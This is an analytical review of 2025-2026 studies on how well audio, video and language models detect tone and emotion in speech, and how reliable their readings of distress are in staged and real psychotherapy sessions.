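A model might ignore tone because its encoder discards it, or because the language model doesn't use what the encoder passes on. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for where four open models lose tone. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles: confused, happy, sad, laughing, whispering, carefully enunciated and ordinary.

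At each layer of a model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the style from the model's internal numbers, then tested it on a speaker left out of its training. If the classifier succeeds, that layer contains information about the style. The researchers also asked the three models that can answer questions to describe the tone in words. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time on either test.

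| Measure | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy, late in the encoder | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Classifier accuracy, final layer | 79% | 74% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 20% | 54% | 23% |
| Accuracy of its answers for sad speech | 4% | 30% | 2% |

The encoders clearly keep information about tone. Even Whisper, the fourth model, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech, reached about 83% in its late layers. Qwen2-Audio still had almost all of this information in its final layer, but its answers were only slightly better than guessing. Chroma lost much of it on the way into its language model, recovered part of it, and then lost some again.

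The gap between the classifiers and the models' answers is somewhat exaggerated, because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the seven styles and the models were not. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni often described sad speech as "sleepy", which was scored as wrong even though the model had evidently detected the slow, low-energy delivery. A therapist might find "sleepy" more useful than "neutral".

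#### Content-driven and acoustic-driven models

Koduru and colleagues also measured whether each model's answers depended more on the sentence or on how the speaker said it. They used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when knowing one thing says nothing about another and 1 when it determines it completely:

$$\text{reliance on content} = \frac{\text{NMI(answer, words)}}{\text{NMI(answer, words)} + \text{NMI(answer, style)}}$$

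Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98 and Chroma 0.84, so the researchers call them content-driven. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.27, which makes it acoustic-driven. Qwen2-Audio and Chroma both described a sentence about the weather as neutral in all seven speaking styles. Chroma also described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven, even when the speaker was laughing or whispering.

But the formula is biased towards content, because the recordings contain many different sentences and only seven styles. When the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups to even this out, the scores fell to 0.79 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.32 for Chroma and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma would then count as acoustic-driven. The difference between the two Qwen models is much better supported than the division into two types.

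#### Why the answers leave it out

The researchers attribute the difference between the Qwen models to training. Qwen2.5-Omni was trained to produce speech as well as text, which favors preserving tone, while Qwen2-Audio was trained to produce only text. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also have different connectors and language models, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

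*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training matters. Training an audio model on single words paired with their transcripts raised its accuracy at spotting keywords by 76 points but lowered its accuracy on emotion by 14 points, to 21%. Brief further training on acted emotional speech then raised emotion accuracy to 51% and lowered keyword accuracy by only five points. The model had the capacity for both skills, but the training on transcripts did not require it to keep track of emotion.

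There is also evidence that the unused information can affect a model's answers. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four models on recordings that differed in tone but not in words. When they altered a model's internal state at the layer where the tone was clearest, its answers shifted towards the tone they had chosen. The method would need more work before it could be used as a fix, because it biased all the answers rather than correcting only the wrong ones. One of the four models, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, had a different problem, because its encoder lost most of the emotion before passing anything to the language model.

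### Prompts and further training

Users can change a model's prompt but not how its developer trained it. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompts with two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Even with the best prompt for each collection, both models scored below conventional trained systems on all 30 collections where a comparison was possible.

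The prompt made a large difference. On CREMA-D, a collection in which actors say the same twelve sentences in six emotions, Qwen2-Audio had an average F1 of 66% when the prompt asked directly for the emotion, but 20% when it asked for a transcript first. Transcribing probably made the model rely more on the words, which don't indicate the emotion in CREMA-D.

Asking for a transcript first helped Qwen2-Audio on six of the seven collections of more natural speech, where the words carry more of the emotion. Asking it to describe the voice first worked best on 18 of the 35 collections, and almost all of those 18 contained acted speech. Audio Flamingo 3 usually did best with the direct question. A prompt that works for one model and one kind of speech may therefore fail for another, so a clinic would need to test prompts on speech like its clients' to choose a good one.

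Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-Audio's F1 by an average of 24 points over its best prompt, and the fine-tuned model beat the conventional systems on 10 of the 30 comparable collections. Zhang and colleagues left the audio encoder unchanged and adjusted only a tiny part of the language model, so the encoder's output must already have contained much more information about emotion than the original model used. This agrees with what Koduru and colleagues found inside Qwen2-Audio.

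The fine-tuned model averaged 66% on acted speech but only 40% on natural speech. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use tone, but these results suggest it learns actors' deliberate tones much more easily than the tones of ordinary conversation.

### Comparison with human listeners

People also find it hard to read emotion from voices, so a model's low score doesn't necessarily mean it is worse than people. *When the Body Speaks and the Tone Echoes* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2025) compared three Gemini models with existing human results on the EU-Emotion Stimulus Set, a standard collection of acted emotions. The test used recordings of vocal tone and gestures. Each model answered a multiple-choice question about each item 20 times, for 9,360 answers in all.

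The experimental version of Gemini 2 Pro did not differ significantly from people on vocal tone (p = .416), but it was significantly worse on gestures (p = .001). There could still be a real difference on tone, but the result is evidence against the idea that the models can barely read it.

The models can perform close to human level and still be inaccurate. In a conference abstract, Piterman and colleagues report that the models did better on gestures than on voices. If the models were worse than people on gestures but level with them on voices, then people must have found the voices considerably harder than the gestures. A therapist who relied on such a model would get a judgment of the voice about as accurate as another person's, and people are often wrong on this test.

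The models also recognised positive emotions better than negative ones. This was true of all three models for gestures and of the more advanced ones for voices. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since lists of basic emotions usually contain several easily confused negative emotions and only one or two positive ones. But if the same difference appeared in therapy, a model would do worst on the emotions that clients most often come to talk about. Human therapists, by contrast, tend to overestimate how bad their clients feel.

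### Live voice systems

The newest voice systems take in speech and reply in speech during a live conversation. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, June 2026) tested four of them: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. One of its scenarios comes closer than any other in these tests to a client who hides distress. The system plays an emergency dispatcher who calls back after a dropped call, and the caller says, while crying, "Sorry, I didn't mean to call. It was an accident — everything's fine."

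All four systems ended the call as routine in all five attempts, just as they did when the caller was calm. Yet three of the four reliably answered yes when the researchers played the crying clip and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed. The smaller Qwen system, Omni Flash, also said yes to the crying clip, but said yes to the calm clip in 15 of 20 attempts.

The researchers then told the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded. A stricter version also told them not to end the call based only on the caller's words if the voice suggested distress. The systems mentioned the distress more often, but they still ended the call in 39 of 40 attempts. The basic instructions may have encouraged them to end it by describing the call as short and routine. The scenario used synthetic speech and one opening clip, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

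A much larger test followed in September. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on VoxParity, a set of 183 scenarios. In each scenario, the words stay the same, but the voice or background sound changes, and this changes the right action. In one, a caller to an elder-care service says "I'm alright, dear" in a slurred voice, and the system should arrange a welfare check. The four leading systems all detected the slurring but carried on with a routine check-in.

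Mangla tested whether 23 systems use the voice at all by giving them both the recordings and the transcripts and measuring how much better they did with the recordings. Eleven improved by significantly more than a system that works only from a transcript. This is the best evidence that some current models act on what they detect in a voice, though about half showed no clear sign of doing so. Only one of the seven live systems that could take this test passed it.

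The leading systems were much better at acting on alarm than on quieter emotions. After detecting panic, gasping or grief, they still followed the words in 6% of cases, compared with 52% for confusion, resignation, tears, sarcasm and similar states. Human volunteers also followed the words more often with the quiet states, but less often than the systems. On the same calls, volunteers did so in 26% of cases and the systems in 57%, including cases where the emotion went undetected. Mangla chose the two groups of emotions after seeing the results, so another study needs to confirm the difference. If it holds, these systems are most likely to detect and then disregard cues like a flat "I'm fine".

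Clear instructions helped the leading systems. They scored 33 points higher than the words alone could explain when a scenario included a rule for the relevant emotion, but no higher without one. Therapists learn similar if-then rules for responding to ruptures, so a developer could write such rules for a therapy tool.

VoxParity's main comparison with people is less secure. After a correction for guessing, the leading systems recognised 77% of the cues and the volunteers 79%. But a Gemini model had approved most of the clips for the test, which favours cues that models can detect. On 39 cues that human listeners had confirmed, the systems recognised 35% and people 75%. That comparison is biased against the systems, because the Gemini model had rejected most of those clips. Nearly all the clips also use the same synthetic voice.

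A tool that only reports to a therapist has to describe the client's voice accurately, even though it doesn't have to choose an action. In a separate run, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a sentence about how each caller sounded before it acted. Many of its descriptions were too mild, such as "stressed and weary" for a caller who was sobbing. Mangla examined 30 descriptions that understated, denied or mislabelled the emotion in calls where the model had followed the words. In 22 of these cases, the same model had picked the right answer from a list of options. A therapist who read only the written summary would miss distress that the model could have identified from such a list.

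## Tests on role-played therapy recordings

Therapy sessions are confidential, so researchers mostly test models on staged ones. *MOCC-R1* (2026) lists what several recent collections contain: scenes from a television series, computer-generated dialogues, role-plays, and a mixture of real and simulated clients. Although the client in a role-play is still performing, role-plays are closer to therapy than clips of actors repeating one sentence, because a therapist asks questions and the client answers at some length.

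CBT-Audio is the most detailed of these tests. Hu and colleagues took 96 teaching videos of cognitive behavioural therapy from YouTube, about 20 hours of material, and used software to extract 1,802 turns in which the client speaks. Ten open audio language models rated the client's distress in each turn from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed). Each model received a transcript of the previous three turns, along with the current turn as a recording, a transcript, or both. The researchers left out commercial models because sending such sensitive speech to an outside company raises privacy problems.

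The table gives each model's mean absolute error in points of the scale, and the share of ratings within one point of the reference label when the model had both inputs:

| Model | Recording only | Transcript only | Both | Within one point (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.824 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.813 | 88.2% |
| Ultravox-v0.5 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 81.4% |
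| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 80.6% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 1.062 | 1.133 | 0.987 | 81.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.129 | 1.089 | 1.079 | 72.9% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 1.106 | 1.115 | 1.104 | 74.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.156 | 1.143 | 1.106 | 71.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 1.114 | 1.156 | 1.137 | 68.8% |
| SALMONN-7B | 1.606 | 1.585 | 1.601 | 34.4% |

Scores in the recording-only column reflect both words and tone, so the better test of tone is whether adding the recording to the transcript helps. It did for eight of the ten models, and the gain was statistically significant for four (Gemma, Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3). SALMONN did significantly worse with the recording added.

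Gemma's gain was 0.026 points, equivalent to moving one rating in 38 a point closer to the label. Kimi-Audio had the largest gain, 0.146 points. Even these gains may slightly overstate the benefit of hearing tone. Some models can't run without sound, so in the transcript-only condition the researchers gave them a second of silence, which could have made their ratings less accurate. The transcripts also came from speech-recognition software, so a recording might help by correcting transcription errors rather than by conveying tone.

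The significance tests treat the 1,802 turns as independent, but 38 of the 96 recordings are parts of four long role-plays. A model that happens to read one of those performers well scores higher on hundreds of turns, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

Gemma's 90.0% is also less impressive than it sounds because it includes ratings one point off the label. The published error figures imply that Gemma matched the label exactly on about 38% of turns and was one point off on about 52%.

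### A near-tearful student and a laughing driver

Hu and colleagues describe seven cases and give the ratings of the three best models. In one, a student with depression tells her therapist that she hardly leaves the house and has missed several lectures. When the therapist asks what she thinks about before a lecture, she answers, "I don't really see the point anymore," and adds that she can't be bothered to try. She hesitates and sounds close to tears, and the reference label is 5.

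Qwen3-Omni and Ultravox rated her distress at 3 from the transcript alone and at 4 with the recording, a one-point change in the right direction. Gemma rated it 4 every time, and no model gave a 5 under any condition. A therapist who heard that sentence would probably ask whether she meant lectures or life in general, but a distress rating of 4 or 5 doesn't show that the question is needed.

Another client, who is afraid of driving, rates how much anxiety each step would cause. The client gives the driver's door a seven and the passenger's door a six. When the therapist asks about starting the car, the client laughs and says "That's a nine." The reference label is 1 because the client sounds relaxed.

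| Model | Recording only | Transcript only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ultravox | 2 | 4 | 4 |

When the models had only the recording, they gave more weight to the laughter than to the number. Adding a transcript of the same recording brought their ratings back up.

The label of 1 is defensible as a description of how the client sounds, but the therapist also needs the client's answer of nine. In exposure therapy, that number helps the therapist decide which exercise to try first. The laugh could also be nervous. Hu and colleagues had experts check that their interpretations of the voices were clinically plausible, but nobody can check what a client in a role-play feels. The transcript also has the client saying "That's a nine" twice, the second time as a question, which looks like the therapist repeating the answer. If so, the models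 were partly rating the therapist's voice.

Sound can also mislead the models. In one example, a client who has just finished a hard exposure exercise says "I feel proud" in a lifted voice, and the label is again 1. Two models rated the transcript 1 and the third rated it 2, but all three rated the recording 3, apparently because they mistook excitement for distress. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for the client's "emotional intensity", and the definition of level 3 includes "clear emotional activation", which fits pride quite well.

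### Labels from another AI model

Software, rather than people, labelled the full set of 1,802 turns. OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 took the audio of each turn and wrote a sentence or two about how the client felt. A second program then chose the level, out of five, whose definition was closest in wording to that description. Hu and colleagues ran this process three times and used the middle result. The three runs were within a point of each other on 94.3% of turns, which shows that the method is consistent but not that the labels are correct.

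When the researchers asked gpt-audio-1.5 for a number directly, its answers clustered at the low end, especially at level 1. The researchers preferred the indirect method because it spread the labels over all five levels. A wider spread makes it easier to tell models apart, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. The prompt included two sample descriptions that repeat the definitions of levels 1 and 4 almost word for word, which may have biased the labels towards those levels.

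To check the labels, five experts with backgrounds in clinical work, counselling or mental health research rated 194 turns from eight recordings. The median of their ratings was within one point of the AI label on 81.4% of the turns and differed from it by an average of 0.856 points.

Over the whole collection, Gemma's ratings were 0.720 points from the AI labels, so they seem closer to those labels than the experts' ratings are. The comparison is imperfect because the experts rated only about a tenth of the turns, and those turns may be unusually hard. If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is that Gemma and gpt-audio-1.5 share rating tendencies that clinicians don't have. Part of Gemma's score would then reflect its similarity to gpt-audio-1.5.

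The experts didn't agree closely with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across a group, was 0.439, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Any two experts gave the same rating about half the time. A model could therefore differ from the label on many turns and still give a rating that one of the experts would have given.

The AI labels are more trustworthy for comparing models, because the ten models ranked in nearly the same order on them as on the experts' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.882). This agreement supports findings such as Gemma being better than Phi-4. It gives little support to the finding that recordings help, because most of those gains are far smaller than the gaps between models.

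### What a constant guess would score

The error from giving every client the same rating, such as 2, depends on how common each label is. Hu and colleagues show the label counts only in a chart, but SALMONN's scores allow an estimate.

SALMONN's ratings had almost no relation to the labels, as if it nearly always gave the same answer. Suppose that answer was 4. With recordings alone, 34.2% of its ratings were within one point of the label, so 34.2% of the labels must be 3, 4 or 5. Its mean absolute error was 1.606, and its mean squared error, which penalises large errors more, was 3.721. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the shares of turns with each label, then

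$$p_1 + p_2 = 0.658$$

$$3p_1 + 2p_2 + p_3 + p_5 = 1.606$$

$$9p_1 + 4p_2 + p_3 + p_5 = 3.721$$

The solution is about 20% of turns at level 1, 46% at level 2, 25% at level 4, and 9% at levels 3 and 5 together. The equations can't separate those last two levels, so the results for a constant guess are ranges:

| Constant guess | Mean absolute error | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 66% to 75% |
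| Always 3 | 1.11 to 1.29 | 71% to 80% |

Six of the ten models had a larger error than a constant guess of 2, whichever inputs they received. Gemma had a smaller error than the constant guess, and Qwen3-Omni probably did too.

This estimate depends on the assumption about SALMONN. The numbers would also fit if SALMONN had always answered 1 or 5, but then about half of the labels would be 3, and none of the seven published cases has that label. The best constant guess would then be 3, with an error of 0.71 to 0.79, about as good as Gemma's best result. Under either assumption, a model that always gave the same answer could achieve an error of 0.7 to 1.0 points on this collection.

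Always answering 3 would also put at least 71% of ratings within one point of the label, so the experts' 81.4% agreement with the AI labels seems much less reassuring.

With both inputs, Gemma gets a weighted kappa of 0.535, compared with 0 for a constant guess, so it distinguishes more distressed turns from less distressed ones. Some models with large errors can do this too. MiniCPM-o's error was 1.079, but its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.503 with the labels, nearly the same as Ultravox's. It put the turns in roughly the right order but gave them the wrong scores, as the vision-language models did with elated faces. A clinic with enough rated recordings could correct some of this by adjusting the scale.

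### The most distressed clients

Rating a calm client as mildly uneasy adds as much to the average error as rating an overwhelmed client one point too low. Errors at levels 4 and 5 matter most for safety, but Hu and colleagues don't report errors by level, even in their appendices.

The totals only loosely limit how often Gemma could have badly underrated highly distressed turns. With both inputs, it was off by two points or more on 10% of turns, or about 180. If the estimated label shares are right, about 450 to 620 turns are highly distressed, with a label of 4 or 5. Gemma would have badly underrated 29% to 40% of these turns if all 180 large errors were ratings that were too low for them, and none if all the large errors were on calmer turns. The same score in the table could therefore come from a model that would be dangerous or one that might be quite useful.

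The experts' ratings don't fill this gap, because the eight recordings they rated don't include the collection's demonstration of how to talk with a client about suicide. Anyone who reran the models could use the published label file to work out the errors at each level.

### Why recordings help here when models mostly follow the words

Models relied heavily on the words on LISTEN, while most benefited from the sound on CBT-Audio. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gemma also got most of its information from the words on CBT-Audio. Its score was 0.746 with the transcript alone and changed only to 0.720 with the recording.

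Rating distress is also easier to get partly right than naming an emotion. A model that detects only that a voice is shaky can't tell fear from grief, so it would often get no credit on LISTEN. On CBT-Audio, it can raise its rating from 3 to 4 and get closer to the label. Koduru and colleagues found that models keep a lot of information about tone that seldom changes their answers, and weak evidence has more chances to change an answer on a five-point scale.

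Words and delivery probably agree most of the time, which would keep the average gain small even for a model that was good at noticing mismatches. *E-THER* (Tahir, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough count of mismatches between words and faces, based on 18 recorded sessions between a clinical psychologist and volunteers recruited from campuses and the community. Raters marked a mismatch in 161 of 789 exchanges, or 20.4%. A psychologist who checked 100 of the exchanges disagreed with the raters about whether there was a mismatch in eight. If voices mismatch words about as often in CBT-Audio, and the recording helps only on those turns, then Qwen3-Omni's average gain of 0.06 points would be an average gain of about 0.3 points on those turns. Nobody has measured this, but it would fit the published cases, in which the recording helped most when the voice and the words diverged.

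For the client who is afraid of driving, Qwen3-Omni responded to the laughter when it had only the recording, but its answer moved closer to what the words expressed when it also had the transcript. Over the whole collection, its error was slightly higher with the transcript than without it (0.813 against 0.785). Qwen2.5-Omni had a similar problem on LISTEN, where adding a transcript of neutral words lowered its accuracy. Someone using Qwen3-Omni to follow a client's distress might get better results without the transcript, while someone using Gemma should include it.

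The AI labels could understate what tone adds if gpt-audio-1.5 relies on the words when it describes a client, or overstate it if the tested models misinterpret voices in the same ways as gpt-audio-1.5. Expert ratings of a few hundred turns in which words and voice clearly disagree would be more informative than another thousand AI labels.

The results probably understate the value of sound because of how the researchers cut the clips. They dropped turns shorter than two seconds to remove replies such as "yeah" and "okay", which would also have removed a flat "I'm fine" with nothing after it. The clips appear to start at the client's first word, which would leave out the silence after a difficult question. Hu and colleagues mention such silences as a possible sign of avoidance. Because the earlier turns are provided only as text, a model can't detect that a client who sounded lively a minute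 ago now sounds flat.

### Staged sessions on video

Many videos of staged therapy are available, but few have reliable emotion labels. For *Towards AI-Assisted Psychotherapy*, Haydarov, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) collected 1,441 role-played sessions from YouTube, totaling about 164 hours. They estimated the client's valence and arousal with two specialist classifiers, one using the face and the other the voice. They marked a moment as "emotional dissonance" when the two estimates of either valence or arousal differed by more than 0.5. In one video, the method flagged a client who was recalling runs with her husband and wondering about running alone again.

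A therapist might want to know when a client's face and voice disagree, but a disagreement between the two classifiers doesn't establish that, since either classifier could be wrong. Across the collection, the voice estimates tended to be more positive than the face estimates. If the voice classifier scores 0.3 too high and the face classifier 0.3 too low, the method will report dissonance in a client whose face and voice match. Haydarov and colleagues describe the measure as exploratory, which seems right.

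A second collection, MESC, consists of scenes from the television drama *In Treatment*, with 28,762 utterances and seven emotion labels. Le, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Reinforce Trustworthiness in Multimodal Emotional Support System* that their system achieved the best results so far on MESC. They also explain that GPT-3.5 drafted the labels before experts refined them. GPT-3.5 takes only text, so the drafts could not have reflected an actor's face or voice. Experts who start from a draft tend to leave some of its mistakes, and a test with such labels would favour models that rely on the words.

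*Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Contextual Analysis in Therapy Sessions Using Video Large Language Models* (Jafri, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes the design closest to a tool that a therapist might use. The system cuts a session into the stretches where the client speaks. For each stretch, existing models produce preliminary emotion labels from the transcript and the audio. A video language model then receives those labels, the transcript, the preceding conversation and the video. It returns an emotion, an explanation of the cues behind it, a list of observations and a confidence estimate. The system combines these answers into a timeline of the client's emotions over the session.

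Most tests stop at a single clip, so the timeline fills a gap. The study's abstract describes the preliminary results as promising but gives no accuracy figure and doesn't specify whether the sessions were staged. The study is evidence that such a timeline can be produced without special training data, but not that it matches the client's emotions. Testing that would require ratings from the client or from therapists at many points in the same session.

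## Studies of real patients

The psychotherapy clinic at the University of Trier in Germany films its sessions, and its patients fill in questionnaires before and after each one. Researchers there and at the University of Augsburg can compare an automatic reading of a session with the patient's own account, a comparison that isn't possible with role-played sessions.

### Faces in the Trier sessions

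*Validation and application of the Non-Verbal Behavior Analyzer* (Terhürne, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) used one recorded session of cognitive behavioural therapy from each of 183 patients. Trained psychology graduates watched 105 of the recordings and continuously rated the patient's valence and arousal from −1 to +1. The team trained a specialist model on 55 of these recordings to estimate both ratings from face shape, head position and 17 facial muscle movements.

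On the other 50, the model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at an average of .37 for valence and .44 for arousal. They matched some of the rises and falls in the human ratings but missed many others. For models that tracked only the body, the correlations for valence were close to zero.

The team then averaged the model's ratings over each session for 128 patients. After these sessions, patients and therapists had rated how strongly the patient felt seven emotions. The model's averages didn't correlate significantly with any of the patients' own ratings. Therapists did report slightly more shame, anxiety and sadness in patients whose faces the model rated as more negative. The strongest of these correlations, −.23 for shame, accounts for about 5% of the variation. The team found four significant correlations among the 28 tested (two scales, seven emotions and two raters), and chance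 alone would produce one or two.

Terhürne and colleagues suggest that people with mental disorders often find it hard to perceive their own emotions, so the model may capture something that self-reports miss. That could be true of some patients, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned emotion as outside observers perceive it, and therapists are outside observers too. Averaging over a session also hides short episodes. A patient who cries for five minutes may remember the whole session as sad, but those five minutes barely change a fifty-minute average.

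### Adding the voice and the words

In *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics*, Hallmen, Funk and colleagues (2026) later returned to the sessions that people had rated, by then 106 sessions from 88 patients. This study is separate from the one on computer-generated faces. They used three specialist models rather than a conversational one: EmoNet for the face, EmoW2V for the voice and XLM-T for the sentiment of the transcript.

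For each moment of a session, the specialist models produce a few emotion scores and about 2,000 other numbers that describe the face, voice and words. The researchers reduced each to summary figures for the whole session, such as the average, lowest and highest. They used fairly simple statistical methods, mostly a form of linear regression, to predict nine questionnaire scores from these figures. Patients had reported their symptoms and well-being before the session, and afterwards both patient and therapist had rated the patient's positive and negative emotions during it.

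The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The middle column uses the best setup the researchers found for each score, and the last column uses one neural network for all nine:

| Questionnaire score | Best setup for each score | One neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, overall | .490 | .219 |
| Symptoms, depression | .493 | .237 |
| Symptoms, anxiety | .262 | .088 |
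| Well-being, five-point scale | .337 | .223 |
| Well-being, 0 to 100 | .404 | .354 |
| Negative emotions, rated by patient | .366 | .144 |
| Positive emotions, rated by patient | .447 | .309 |
| Negative emotions, rated by therapist | .403 | .191 |
| Positive emotions, rated by therapist | .456 | .233 |
| Average | .406 | .222 |

Unlike the 2022 face model's predictions, these correlated with patients' own ratings of their emotions. The pattern for symptoms also reversed. In 2022, more negative facial expressions predicted anxiety but not depression, and Terhürne and colleagues reasoned that depressed people show less emotion. Hallmen and colleagues predicted depression much better than anxiety, using the same questionnaire and many of the same sessions. The newer system also used the patients' words, which may explain the change, but the reversal is a reason not to draw strong conclusions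 from any single row.

#### Where the .406 comes from

The average of .406 depends on choosing a different setup for each score. With one setup for all nine scores, the best average was .281. The researchers varied the inputs, the statistical method, the part of the session and the amount of smoothing, which ranged from none to an average over the whole session. For example, the 0-to-100 well-being score was easiest to predict from the middle third of the session. They trained about 380,000 combinations, or roughly 42,000 for each score.

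Some scores may really need different setups. But picking the best of many results also picks the luckiest. With 106 sessions, a correlation of about .28 has a standard error of about .09. Suppose seven setups were equally good and their chance errors were unrelated. The best of seven such results is, on average, 1.35 standard errors above their true value:

$$0.28 + 1.35 \times 0.09 \approx 0.40$$

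So luck alone could produce the whole gain with only seven independent setups. Real setups share much of their error, so it would take more than seven, but the researchers had thousands. They ranked the setups by the lower end of each confidence interval rather than by the correlation, which favours consistent results and reduces the effect of luck. They acknowledge that only a test on new patients can remove that effect.

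A clinic must choose its setup before seeing the results, so .281 is the better estimate of the performance it could expect. This corresponds to about 8% of the variation in the scores. Even .281 may be somewhat high, because the researchers compared setups on these same patients.

The researchers also predicted the scores from the therapist's face, voice and words alone. The average correlation was .285, again with the setup chosen for each score. This may be because therapists mirror their patients or talk about the patients' troubles. Adding the therapist's data to the patient's made the predictions worse, lowering the correlation to .336.

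#### Whether human ratings still help

Hallmen and colleagues also added the human raters' valence and arousal ratings to the automatic measurements. The average correlation rose from .406 to .448, and seven of the nine scores improved. With only nine scores to compare, the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = .098). The researchers conclude that a clinic could do without human ratings, which take about as long as the session.

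This is reasonable advice about cost, but it doesn't show that the software reads emotion as well as people do. The two human ratings alone reached .394, almost as high as the 2,000 automatic measurements combined. The human ratings also seemed to help most with patients' ratings of their own negative emotions, where the correlation was .539 with them and .366 without them. Of the nine scores, that one is probably the closest to what a therapist would want from an emotion reader, although one score out of nine can stand out by chance.

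#### A questionnaire score is not a momentary feeling

The system can predict questionnaire results without following the patient's emotions. In a separate experiment, Hallmen and colleagues tested how well software could match the human ratings from moment to moment. The most accurate version reached average correlations of .26 for valence and .29 for arousal. These were lower than the .37 and .44 that the face model reached in 2022, though the two studies divided the patients differently.

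The researchers also tried a neural network that first estimated valence and arousal, then used those estimates to predict the questionnaire scores. The best average correlation was .078. The more successful systems predict the scores directly from the measurements, so they could be using anything that distinguishes more distressed patients from less distressed ones, including what the patients talk about.

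Most of the patients also contributed only one session. The study therefore shows that the system has some ability to tell patients with severe symptoms from those with mild ones, but not that it can detect when a patient is worse than last week. In the early experiments, predictions got worse when the researchers adjusted each patient's measurements to that patient's own average, as you would expect if the system mostly compares patients with each other.

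### What the words alone reveal

In the Trier study, transcripts were the most useful single source. They gave an average correlation of .313, which rose to .337 with the voice added, .392 with the face added and .406 with both. All four figures come from the best-performing setup for each score, so the gain from adding the face may be partly due to chance.

*Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts* (Lalk, Targan and colleagues, 2025) used only transcripts, from a larger set of sessions at the same clinic (553 sessions with 124 patients). The researchers fine-tuned a language model to sort sentences into 27 emotions and "neutral". Like the models in the Trier video studies, it only classifies and can't converse. They trained it on 54,000 Reddit comments, which they had machine-translated into German. Its agreement with human labels on other Reddit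 comments was moderate (an average kappa of .42). Nobody had labelled the emotions in the therapy transcripts, so its accuracy on patients' sentences is unknown.

Lalk and colleagues ran the model on 233,648 sentences spoken by patients and averaged the results for each session. These averages predicted symptom severity with a correlation of .50. The best setup with face, voice and words had reached .490 on the same questionnaire. Lalk and colleagues had about five times as many sessions to learn from, so the comparison isn't even, but it gives little reason to think this task requires a camera.

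A mediocre classifier can do well here partly because its errors average out over about 400 sentences per session. The task also suits text analysis because the questionnaire covers problems that patients come to therapy to discuss, such as fear, low mood and hopelessness, over the past week. If a patient calmly says, "I was terrified on Tuesday," the sentence raises the model's fear score, in line with her questionnaire, even though she isn't afraid now.

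The same method was much worse at predicting how patients rated the working relationship with their therapist (a correlation of .20). A patient who is withdrawing from the therapist may say nothing about it, so a transcript is probably a poor way to detect a rupture in that relationship.

#### Newer models and quieter emotions

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models on transcripts from a collection of 1,610 real therapy sessions with 37 clients. The models and six trained students rated nine emotions from 1 to 5 for 450 client statements. The models received each statement with the five turns before it.

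The table gives agreement with the students for the oldest model and the best one, along with the students' agreement among themselves. The measure is an intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement:

| Emotion | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Students with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Fear | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Sadness | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Depression | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
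| Enjoyment | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Disgust | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Anger | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Contempt | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The largest gains were in anxiety, fear, sadness and depression, which matter a great deal in therapy. The four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also had higher average agreement on emotions than GPT-4o-mini. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's sadness ratings runs from −0.16 to 0.77. But there was a gain for every emotion, which is a good reason not to judge current models by 2024 results.

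The figures also look higher than the agreement between two individuals would, because this version of the measure describes averaged ratings. If $r$ is the agreement between two single raters, the agreement for an average of six is

$$\frac{6r}{1 + 5r}$$

The students' 0.72 for sadness therefore corresponds to only about 0.30 between any two of them. The plain correlation between Gemini's sadness ratings and the students' was 0.615. The students were not clinicians, but they were psychology majors or had taken at least two courses in psychology or counselling. They worked from transcripts, so the result shows that a model can judge what a client's words express about as well as trained students can. Neither the model nor the students could hear whether a client said "I'm fine" in a flat voice.

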